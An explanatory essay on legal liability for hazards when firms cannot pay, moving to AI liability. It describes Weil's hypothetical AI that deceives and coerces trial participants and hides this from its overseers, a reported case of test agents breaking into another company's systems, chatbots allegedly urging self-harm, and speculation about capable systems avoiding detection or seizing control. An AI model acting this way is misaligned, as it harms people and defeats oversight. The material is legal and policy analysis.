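Less obviously, a borrower may take more care when secured debt, such as a mortgage, is repaid before accident victims. Che and Spier imagine a taxi owner who borrows $300 to buy a medallion and expects to earn $200 from it. Driving carefully takes effort he values at $18 and reduces the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20% to 10%. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and carries no interest, so the owner has $200 to lose. Driving carefully saves him $20 on average, so he does it. If the law puts accident victims ahead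 of the lender, the lender asks for about $333 back to cover the risk. The owner then has only $167 to lose, and driving carefully would save him $16.70, which is less than the $18 of effort, so he doesn't do it.

A little secured debt can therefore encourage care. But the owner can also borrow against his $200 of earnings and spend the money, so that victims can't collect anything and an accident costs him nothing. Che and Spier propose repaying lenders before victims only up to a fixed limit, $300 in this example. Any lending beyond that would be repaid after the victims.

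Scholars disagree about how far companies will go to avoid paying damages. Lynn LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that most businesses were already judgment-proof or could become so between the start of a lawsuit and the judgment. Most of the largest had not done so because restructuring was costly and would look bad, and insurance was cheap. In *Judgment proofing* (1999), Schwarcz accepted that some companies would shield their assets but thought this unlikely to end liability as LoPucki feared. LoPucki later pointed out in *Against Limited Liability* that competition adds to the pressure to avoid liability, because a company that keeps enough capital and insurance to pay its victims has higher costs than a rival that does not.

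Bankruptcy can also limit what victims receive. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while most lawsuits against it stop and a court works out how much each creditor will get. A company can file while it is still solvent, as the profitable asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville did in 1982 when it faced a mass of injury claims. The Californian utility PG&E filed in 2019 after a series of wildfires. Bankruptcy can help victims who sue late by keeping earlier claimants from taking all the money, but it doesn't increase the company's assets.

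### Evidence from small companies in dangerous trades

A large company can hand a dangerous job to a small one that cannot pay for the consequences. In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and gave the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two of its former employees. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that Kepone dust covered the factory floor, fumes sometimes stopped the traffic outside, and both companies illegally discharged waste into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

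Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same pattern across the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, such as workplace carcinogens. The delay gives a company time to move the work elsewhere before anyone sues. Using data for 1967 to 1980, they linked changes in liability law in the early 1970s to the rate at which small companies entered risky industries. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies handing over risky work.

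This figure is indirect evidence. A regression on the number of small companies can show that they multiplied where the hazards were greater, but not why each one was founded. A large company may hire a specialist because it is cheaper or better at the job. The study also doesn't measure whether the work became more dangerous after it moved. Other research gives mixed support. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found that companies whose employees worked with hazardous materials kept fewer stages of production in-house, and that small firms' production rose in the affected industries. But Che and Spier cite a 2002 study of the oil industry by Brooks, which found that companies on the whole brought more stages of production in-house as liability increased.

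Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for polluted sites rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which makes a simple comparison misleading. After correcting for this, they found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. They also found signs that small firms responded less than large ones, as the theory predicts for companies with few assets to lose.

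### Evidence from factory pollution

The best evidence on care comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021), which uses a sudden change in American law on toxic waste. The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land, at an average cost of about $43 million for each site on the national priority list. Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site. Courts in some regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so, while courts in others usually made it pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

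In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent was no longer liable for ordinary supervision of a subsidiary, but it was still liable if it directly operated the polluting plant. The ruling therefore protected parents in regions where courts had used the broader tests and changed little for parents elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, looking at plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each.

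In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution apparently came from less care rather than more production. Akey and Appel suggest that output and employment held steady because the costs of clean-up and pollution control often do not rise with each extra unit a plant makes.

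The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts. This strengthens the case that the parents' protection from liability caused it, because that protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also seem to have seen the protection as valuable, since shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% more than expected around the time of the oral arguments.

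The study is good evidence that companies take less care when they expect to pay less, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a catastrophe. It measured routine waste, most of it from plants that kept operating normally and were still subject to other environmental rules. The ruling removed only part of the parents' liability. We therefore can't assume that the 5% to 9% figure applies to a company facing a $100 billion accident. The theory predicts a larger effect when a larger share of the harm goes unpaid, but no experiment of this kind has tested that prediction on disasters.

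Even a government may recover little of what it claims from a large company under the clean-up law. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three went bankrupt, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, an AI company, recently went through the same process. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. The company filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, listing assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

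Parents in several states had sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots harmed their children and led some of them to take their own lives. The company said it took safety seriously, and it introduced limits for users under 18. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* reports that earlier in 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant in one of the lawsuits, agreed to settle several of the families' cases. Other claims remain, including Kentucky's allegation that the chatbots encouraged users to cut, starve or kill themselves and Pennsylvania's that some of the chatbots posed as doctors. According to Mint, the company hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it together, including private lawsuits and regulators' investigations.

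Disney has offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The offer sets the floor for an auction, and the company expects to complete the sale in late November or early December. The platform will close if no buyer will keep it running. In mid-October the company was still asking the court to approve the auction rules, so nobody yet knew how much the remaining claimants would get.

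The lawsuits were only one cause of the bankruptcy. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because of the cost of computing power and specialist staff. At that rate it would lose roughly $100 million in a year, as much as the highest estimate of its assets, so it might well have failed without any injury claims. The alleged harms, though terrible for the families, were also not catastrophic on the scale of a reactor meltdown. And the filing doesn't prove that the company took less care because it had little to lose.

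It does show how quickly an AI company's value can move to where victims can't collect it. Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. Disney later hired its chief executive and several of its technical staff. A court can order the sale of a factory to pay victims, but it has no similar way to recover the value a company loses when its engineers leave.

### Do the largest companies have enough to lose?

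One could reply that Character.AI was small and that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has good reason to be careful. If a company worth $300 billion ran the activity in the example, it could lose far more than the $80 billion needed to make the precaution worth buying.

A company's market value is mostly what investors expect it to earn in future, and an accident can destroy those earnings. Suppose a company is worth $300 billion, of which $30 billion is cash and other property that would keep its value and $270 billion depends on future profits. If the government suspends its product after an accident and customers leave, the $270 billion disappears, and victims with $100 billion of losses can collect at most $30 billion.

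The reply is still partly right about deterrence. The owners lose $270 billion even if nobody sues, so halving the chance of the accident saves them $1.35 billion a year before any damages. They would buy the precaution to protect the business, and liability would add only $150 million a year to what it saves them. This holds only if the accident would ruin the business. If customers stayed, the company would keep its value, and the threat of damages would matter much more.

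Even a company with $300 billion to lose may spend too little on preventing a worse disaster. An accident that killed 100,000 people would do $1.42 trillion of harm at the US government's value of a statistical life. If the yearly chance of that accident is 1 in 1,000, halving it is worth $710 million a year to society but only $150 million a year to the company. The company would spend $400 million a year to halve the chance only if it had at least $800 billion to lose.

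The people who make the decision may also have less at stake than the company does. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose most at companies where executives' pay increased with the volatility of the share price, which rewards them for taking risks. It also rose more at companies close to financial distress. A company that is losing money and needs a success soon may have little left to lose, even if investors valued it highly a year earlier.

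A legislature could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they start a dangerous activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines this policy alongside compulsory insurance. But this requirement can exclude companies whose work is worth doing. If the activity in the example earned $1.2 billion a year, a company with $20 billion could cover the precaution and the expected harm and still make $300 million. A rule that required $100 billion of assets, enough to pay for the accident itself, would exclude that company.

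## Who should be made to pay?

When nobody is liable for a loss, or the liable company has run out of money, the victims bear it, or taxpayers do if the government helps the victims. In the example of the $100 billion accident, $80 billion falls on people who had no say in the activity. Raising that sum through taxes costs the economy more than $80 billion, because taxes distort what people do. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) cites an estimate that raising a dollar in tax costs a developed economy about $1.30, which would bring the total to $104 billion.

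An English judge wrote in *Powell v. Fall* (1880) that a person who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and should give up the machine if it doesn't earn enough to cover the damage (cited in Ketan Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But a modern accident may involve a designer, an operator, a parent company and a bank, and this principle doesn't settle which of them should pay.

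### The cheapest avoider and the wrongdoer

Economists would place liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, often called the cheapest cost avoider. If a plant's operator could remove a fault for $1 million and the company that made its valves could remove it for $100,000, the valve maker should be liable, because it will then make the cheaper repair. Liability has this effect only if the valve maker has enough money to lose.

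Under the corrective justice view, a person who wrongfully harms another owes the victim a moral duty to repair the harm, even if somebody else could have prevented it more cheaply.

Corrective justice and the economic test can give different answers. Suppose a thief steals dynamite from a quarry and destroys a bridge worth $50 million. The quarry's owner had locked the store, as every other quarry does, but a $20,000 alarm would have stopped the theft. Corrective justice would make the thief pay, while the economic test would make the owner pay. The owner would buy an alarm if he expected to pay for damage done with stolen dynamite, but a lawsuit would not deter a penniless thief who has already risked prison.

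Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that justice between the two parties is at the core of tort law, but he gives it little weight when the risk is enormous. Preventing a biological catastrophe, for example, plausibly matters far more than fairness between two litigants. He adds that legal doctrine and ordinary moral thought are divided over when a careful person should pay for harm. I find his argument about prevention persuasive for catastrophes. An owner who has to pay for harm caused by a thief can still sue the thief afterwards, though the suit may recover little.

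### Dividing a $10 billion loss

Often more than one company is responsible. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant does $10 billion of harm, and a court finds the plant's operator 70% responsible and its equipment supplier 30%. The supplier has $50 billion, but the operator is insolvent and has $1 billion left for victims.

When two companies are responsible for the same loss, several liability makes each owe only its own share. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole loss from either company, and a company that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other. Channelling places all the liability on one company, which the law chooses in advance.

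| Rule | Supplier pays | Operator pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 billion | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Joint and several liability | $9 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| Channelling to the operator | nothing | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Channelling to the supplier | $10 billion | nothing | nothing |

The choice also affects safety. If the supplier could halve a 1-in-100 yearly chance of this accident by spending $30 million a year, it would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. Its own expected liability would fall by $15 million a year under several liability and $45 million under joint and several liability, so it would have a financial reason to spend the money only under joint and several liability. That rule would also give the supplier a reason to check whether its customers were careful and could pay their share.

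The drawback is that a company with a minor role can end up paying almost the whole bill. A supplier that was only 5% responsible would pay $9 billion here. Facing that risk, it might stop selling to small customers, including careful ones.

Channelling liability to the insolvent operator is the worst rule in the table for victims, so channelling makes sense only if the chosen company is rich or carries enough insurance. Nuclear law is the main example of channelling. Victims know whom to sue and don't have to work out which of a dozen contractors made the mistake. One company can insure the whole risk, so the contractors don't each need to buy cover for the same accident. But a contractor that owes nothing has no financial reason to be careful unless the operator's contract gives it one.

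The Council of Europe's Lugano Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, combines these rules. Under the terms Boyer and Laffont quote, whoever controls a dangerous activity would be liable for the damage. If control changed hands during a long leak, the successive operators would be jointly and severally liable, but an operator that proved it caused only part of the damage would pay only for that part. Operators could still claim against others, and countries would require them to have insurance or another financial guarantee where appropriate.

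### Parents, directors and shareholders

Victims of an insolvent company can also try to sue the people and companies behind it. If a parent company is liable for its subsidiaries, it can't escape liability by moving a dangerous plant into a subsidiary with few assets. Akey and Appel's study of toxic waste suggests that parent liability affects how companies behave.

The American clean-up law holds the "owners and operators" of a polluted site liable. Courts have struggled to decide how much control makes someone an operator, and Boyer and Laffont list parent companies, officers, directors and shareholders among the unclear cases.

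Personal liability puts at risk the money of the directors and executives who decide how much to spend on safety. In 2026, Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) by the law firm Dickinson Wright. But a director with $50 million could pay almost none of a $100 billion loss, so victims would benefit mainly from any extra care that directors and executives took. Cautious people might also refuse to join the board, leaving the job to people less worried about risk.

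Shareholders have more money between them. If they had to cover the $80 billion shortfall in proportion to their holdings, a pension fund with 1% of the shares would owe $800 million. But few shareholders can inspect a plant, and the wealthiest would have the strongest reason to sell their shares to people with little money.

### Why liable lenders can cause more accidents

Banks look like better candidates, because they have money and already monitor their borrowers. American courts have disagreed about when a bank should pay for a polluted site. The clean-up law exempts a lender that holds property as security without taking part in management. In one case, a court treated Mellon Bank as an operator because it had supervised the borrower closely, but excused two less involved lenders. In the *Fleet Factors* case, the court held a bank liable because its role in the borrower's finances gave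 it an "ability to influence" the business. The judge expected banks facing liability to insist on safer handling of waste.

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that full liability for lenders could cause more accidents. A liable lender charges more for its loans to cover the claims it may face. An accident would bankrupt the borrower, so she pays the extra charge only if there is no accident. This makes avoiding an accident less valuable to her.

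Suppose a plant owner borrows $40 million for a project that earns $100 million unless there is an accident, which would leave the project worthless and do $200 million of harm to other people. For $2.5 million, the owner can cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, but the bank can't see whether she has done so. In the table, competition is assumed to force the bank to charge just enough to break even.

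| Bank's liability for an accident | Owner repays if all goes well | Owner keeps if all goes well | Value to her of taking care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $42.1 million | $57.9 million | $2.9 million | 5% |
| $100 million | $47.4 million | $52.6 million | $2.6 million | 5% |
| $200 million | $66.7 million | $33.3 million | $1.7 million | 10% |

With full liability, victims receive everything they are owed, but accidents are twice as common. The bank cannot fix this by charging the owner as though she would be careful, because even then care would be worth only $2.4 million to her, slightly less than it costs.

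Pitchford concluded that partial liability works best. It should be high enough to put all of the owner's wealth at stake, but not so high that the bank has to charge her for losses beyond that. Requiring owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money would be just as efficient, though partial liability can leave victims with more.

The effects of making a bank liable for harm its borrower causes depend on what the bank knows. Boyer and Laffont found that full liability leads to the right amount of both care and lending if the bank can observe the borrower's profits and precautions. In their later work, *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, they found that a fully liable bank lends too little if it can't observe profits. If it can't observe precautions, it stops too many projects, and the rest are still run with too little care. Partial liability does better in both cases, but sometimes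 the liability needed to make the borrower careful is so high that no bank would lend.

Boyer and Laffont also criticised Pitchford for taking the owner's wealth as given, because the conflict between safety and compensation would disappear if a bank could find an owner rich enough to pay for an accident. In a reply to other critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that the harmful effect is weaker when creditors have more bargaining power. The practical reason, according to the environmental news service edie in *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies*, is that a bank with little competition may respond to liability by lowering its interest rate, so that borrowers have more to lose and take more care.

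Ramakrishnan notes that several leading AI developers work closely with wealthy cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A partner with technical staff and access to the developer's work could learn much more about the developer's precautions than an ordinary bank could, so the case for making it liable is stronger. But a partner may choose to stay out of safety decisions if taking part in them would make it liable.

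Plaintiffs already look for a richer defendant. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google as well as the small company behind Character.AI over her son's suicide (Moody's, *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*). The court let the case go ahead, and Ramakrishnan notes that the two companies later agreed to settle it.

### Developers, deployers and users

Usually, a developer trains an AI model, a deployer puts it to use in a product or business, and a user gives it instructions. Each can prevent different kinds of harm cheaply, so no single party is the cheapest avoider of every accident. The developer can test for dangerous abilities, the deployer can withhold the company's payroll passwords from the system, and the user can avoid reckless requests.

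Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to divide responsibility for harm caused by an AI system. His paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and is described in The Brighter Side of News article *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. Hilbert separates five sets of human choices: the goal the system pursues, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards. For each, a court would ask who made the choice, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how much responsibility should follow. A user who deliberately gets around sensible safeguards would bear some responsibility, but so might a developer that ignored a known weakness in them.

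Hilbert doesn't claim that this will produce exact percentages. When several choices cause one harm that a court can't divide, he points to the American clean-up law, which can make one polluter pay the full cost. He also suggests that companies should sometimes have to prove that they took adequate care, since victims can't see inside their systems. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From Liability Gaps to Liability Overlaps*, go further and suggest the law could assume everyone involved is liable unless they prove they owed no duty of care. They would limit this with partial duties, such as a duty to report a fault but not to fix it. Without a limit like this, a company that supplied a small part of the training data could face a claim for the whole loss.

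For now, American courts mostly have to rely on negligence. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) explains that developers already have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Courts give weight to industry custom, so a developer that skips a safety test its rivals routinely run is more likely to lose. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame each other (Mondaq, *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*).

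Ramakrishnan wants negligence to remain the main rule for developers. In his example, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is harmed. He thinks the university should pay, and that no court would hold the developer liable if it had no reason to distrust the university. Courts have similarly refused to hold component makers strictly liable when another company built a defective product from sound parts.

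He also worries that strict liability would make developers too cautious. If a developer had to pay every time someone used its model's advice on medicine doses to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse many questions it ought to answer. A general subsidy wouldn't solve this, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. Legislators would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which would be impractical.

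This is a good argument against making developers pay for everything people do with their models, but it is weaker when the developer runs the dangerous activity itself. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so no customer shared the blame. Porcaro (2026) responded in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* by proposing strict liability for advanced AI, with the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable.

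### When a criminal uses the model

A criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid will rarely be able to pay for the damage, so his victims may sue the developer instead. The developer can argue that the crime was an intervening cause, a later act by someone else that breaks the legal connection between the developer's conduct and the harm. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer, Mackenzie Arnold warned that courts may accept this defence and leave victims with nobody to sue except small groups with little money. Arnold recommended strict liability for developers and some deployers when attackers use AI against critical infrastructure.

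According to the RAND report, most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling another person's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. Some require it to be especially foreseeable, and others refuse to impose liability even then, as the differing state rules on guns show. AI companies discuss misuse publicly and take precautions against it, so they will find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable. But many of the crimes they warn about have never happened. DT Next's *Product liability* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that the suspect planned the attack with ChatGPT's help.

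Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never pay for misuse, but he thinks strict liability would go too far. His example is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under the cheapest-avoider test, too, the developer should not be liable, because it could have prevented the theft only by refusing to teach programming. Refusing to help with a nerve agent would be a far smaller sacrifice and could prevent far more harm.

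### Models that anyone can copy

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous user. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The developer's last easy chance to prevent harm is before publication, and it usually has more money than the people who misuse the copies.

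But publishing a model's weights also has benefits that the developer can't charge for. Outside researchers can study the model's safety, and a few large companies have less control over the technology. Strict liability for every copy could stop developers from publishing weights, whereas a negligence rule would let a court consider whether releasing a particular model was reasonable.

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, as Harvard Magazine reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026). A company's chatbot is like a dog, whose owner is responsible for it. A low-risk model that thousands of people have copied and modified is more like a fox, which people mostly tolerated although it was hard to control. The fox comparison is useful for describing the copies, but it leaves out the fact that someone chose to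 release the original model.

How much a later user has changed the model also matters. A template bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would treat developers as manufacturers unless somebody else had "substantially altered" the model. If removing the safeguards counted as a substantial alteration, a developer could avoid liability for misuse that it had made easy by publishing the model.

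Product liability may not apply if criminals steal a model's weights, because the developer never sold them. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer could still be liable under negligence law for guarding them badly.

### Contracts that pass the loss on

Companies can also move a loss between themselves by contract. One large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such a term may stop a customer from suing the provider, but it doesn't bind a stranger whom the system injures. The legal publication Lawfare explains that a developer owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and that this duty doesn't come from its contracts. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), quoted in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the Supreme Court of California similarly held that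 a contractual limit on liability was no defence to strict liability in tort.

A developer can also ask its customer for an indemnity, which is a promise to repay what the developer loses in a lawsuit. If victims collect $10 billion from the developer and the customer has only $1 billion, the developer still loses $9 billion. A rich developer with small customers therefore keeps most of its reason to be careful. If the customer could repay the whole $10 billion, the indemnity would remove that reason unless the contract also required the developer to take precautions.

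A developer can also agree to indemnify its customer. A small business that can't inspect a model may be unwilling to use it without such a promise, particularly in California, where it can no longer argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. But a business with full protection has less reason to supervise the system. If both companies can pay and understand the risks, they can agree to put the loss on whichever can prevent it more cheaply, but a customer that has to accept the developer's standard terms can't negotiate this.

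### Victims in another country

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local law may be fairly clear about the company's liability, but not about the American developer's. A patient who wants to sue the developer must find a court with authority over it and establish which country's law applies. Even if she wins at home, she may have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment, because the developer's money is in the United States. The local company may be the only defendant she can realistically sue, although it has less money and didn't train the model.

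Damages also vary between countries. If courts count only lost earnings, the damages for killing someone who would have earned $5,000 a year for 30 years are $150,000, compared with $1.5 million for someone who would have earned $50,000 a year. A company that pays on this basis has a tenth of the incentive to protect the poorer person. The law can also vary within a country. The RAND report notes that each American state has its own tort law and that the place of the injury helps determine which one applies, so a nationwide disaster could lead to lawsuits under many sets of rules.

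A treaty could channel liability for each accident to one company, decide which courts hear the claims and set up a shared fund for victims. Tran considers both channelling and shared funds as possible models for AI, but expects rivalry between governments to make agreement difficult.

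## Can a company be charged for a disaster that has not happened?

Victims can collect more by suing a wealthy parent company or business partner, but some disasters would cost more than any defendant could pay. Several scholars have therefore proposed making companies pay for the risk of such disasters in advance, while they still have money and the courts still work.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies for the risk of a disaster when they cause a near miss, a smaller accident that they can pay for and that shows a far larger one was possible. When a company is liable for a near miss, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company ran, meaning the risk of harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it afterwards. The company would owe these damages even if it had acted without malice or recklessness.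 Weil argues that compensation alone deters too little when nobody can collect for the worst harm, and that this is equally true of well-meaning companies.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some of them into taking part and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred participants fall ill and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so the company owes $10 million in compensation. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, which the company pays as punitive damages, divided among the hundred plaintiffs at $20 million each. Weil argues that the company probably could not have been confident beforehand that the system would fail in such a limited way.

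### How the calculation works

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that one plaintiff should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect.
- *CP* is this plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm for which victims could collect.
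- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury, which measures how far the large risk falls when the company takes measures against the small one.
- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the payable injuries.

The elasticity is 1 if measures that halve the small harm also halve the large risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the large risk by only 10%.

Suppose the company with the $100 billion risk also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of a smaller accident that does $200 million of harm. The company can pay for that harm in full, and the expected harm is $20 million a year. The $400 million precaution halves the chance of both kinds of accident.

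*N* is the $800 million a year of expected harm from the large accident that the company could never pay for. With only one kind of small accident, the two elasticities are the same and cancel out. The punitive damages for each small accident are therefore

*S* = $800 million × ($200 million / $20 million) = $8 billion.

Without these damages, the precaution saves the company $110 million a year, of which $100 million comes from the large accident and $10 million from the small ones. The damages add $400 million to that saving, because the precaution also halves the chance of an $8 billion bill. The total of $510 million equals what the precaution saves society, so the company buys it. The damages also correct the amount of activity. Even with the precaution, the company now faces costs of $910 million a year against earnings of $700 million, so it closes, as it would if it could pay for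 every accident in full.

Weil's clinical-trial figures don't adjust for the chance that the smaller failure happens, as this calculation does. An award of $2 billion makes the company pay for the whole $2 billion risk only if the smaller failure was certain. If that failure had a one-in-ten chance, the company would expect to pay $200 million. The formula accounts for this if *CT* is the *expected* compensation, but Weil suggests that courts could estimate *CT* from the harm the system has actually done, because a company would withdraw a system once it had failed. In the running example, *CT* would then be $200 million instead of $20 million, and the award would fall from $8 billion to $800 million. The precaution would then save the company $150 million a year, and it would not buy it.

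Elasticity determines which small accidents lead to punitive damages. Suppose half of the small accidents are leaks from the equipment that could cause the disaster, and half are lorry crashes. Measures that reduce leaks reduce the risk of disaster by the same proportion, so their elasticity is 1. Safer lorries don't affect that risk, so their elasticity is 0, and the average is 0.5. The company would pay $16 billion in punitive damages for a leak and none for a crash.

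The formula uses elasticity only to divide *N* among the small accidents. If every small accident had an elasticity of 0.1, the ratio would still be 1 and the charge for each would still be $8 billion, even though preventing them would barely reduce the risk of the disaster.

A court also has to decide where uninsurable harm begins. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said he understood that the largest insurance policies covered around $10 billion, though his own paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any company that could show it had more cover. The running example counts only the $80 billion that victims could not collect, because a company charged for the full $100 billion would pay for the first $20 billion twice.

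The victims of a $200 million accident would receive $8.2 billion in total. Weil has suggested legislation to send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. That would reduce their windfall, but victims who kept little of the award would have less reason to refuse a low private settlement.

### Preventing only the small accidents

If the court fixed the award at $8 billion in advance, the company would have more reason to prevent small accidents than to prevent the disaster. A measure that halved only the number of small accidents would save society $10 million a year but save the company $410 million, so the company would be willing to spend $400 million a year on it even though the disaster would remain as likely as before. An emergency shutdown system that halved only the risk of the disaster would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $100 million to the company.

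The distortion disappears if the court recalculates the award after each change. When small accidents become half as frequent, the award per accident doubles to $16 billion, so the company expects to pay the same punitive damages as before. When only the large risk halves, the award falls to $4 billion.

| What the measure halves | Yearly saving to society | Yearly saving to the company, award fixed at $8 billion | Yearly saving to the company, award recalculated |
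|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of accident | $510 million | $510 million | $510 million |
| Small accidents only | $10 million | $410 million | $10 million |
| Large accidents only | $500 million | $100 million | $500 million |

Weil's formula requires recalculation because *N* and *CT* are both inputs. But the court then has to know the chance of each kind of accident and how the company's own measures have changed that chance.

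Recalculation also stops working when small accidents become rare. If the company cut the chance of one to 1 in 40, the right award would be $32 billion, more than the company owns. Once the chance falls below about 1 in 25, the company is judgment-proof against the punitive damages too. If it eliminated small accidents, it would never pay anything for the disaster it might still cause. Weil told AXRP he worried that AI companies might fix the failures that lead to lawsuits without solving the underlying problem.

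### Disasters without warning

Some disasters may have no smaller versions. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his proposal would fail for these, because there would be no near miss to sue over beforehand and no way to collect damages afterward.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested that the most capable AI systems might not cause near misses. Victims can sue when a weak system is caught lying or stealing, but a very capable one might either behave well or do enormous damage without getting caught first. Weil replied that even a dangerous system might not bother to hide, because its goals are too narrow or short-term, or might try to seize control and fail. He also pointed out that the proposal depends on companies expecting near misses, which need never happen if the companies fear the damages enough to make their systems safe.

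The reply works only if a near miss is likely before the disaster, and nobody knows how likely that is for AI. Weil says he sees no strong reason to expect disasters without warning, but that is not evidence that warnings will come. In the running example, a company worth $20 billion can afford the award if a near miss happens once in ten years, but if one happens only once every thousand years, the award would have to be $800 billion.

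### Estimating a risk that did not materialise

To set the award, a jury has to estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests using tests of the AI system. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system was capable of following it, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying the two chances by the size of the harm, then adding the results for all the routes, gives a minimum figure for *N*, since there may be routes nobody has thought of.

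The relevant risk is the one a reasonable person with the company's information would have estimated when the company trained or released the system. Experts can use the accident to decide which routes to disaster to examine, and it may reveal what the company should have known. But the accident should not by itself raise the estimate, because the company had to decide before it happened.

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of fifty about the yearly chance of the large accident. In the running example, the award would be $40 billion if the jury accepted a plaintiffs' estimate of 1 in 20, and $800 million if it accepted a company estimate of 1 in 1,000. Weil replies that every policy for reducing a risk relies on an estimate of its size, stated or not, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is partly right, but a regulator deciding whether to require the $400 million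 precaution needs to know only whether the yearly chance is above about 1 in 130, while a jury has to settle on a specific figure.

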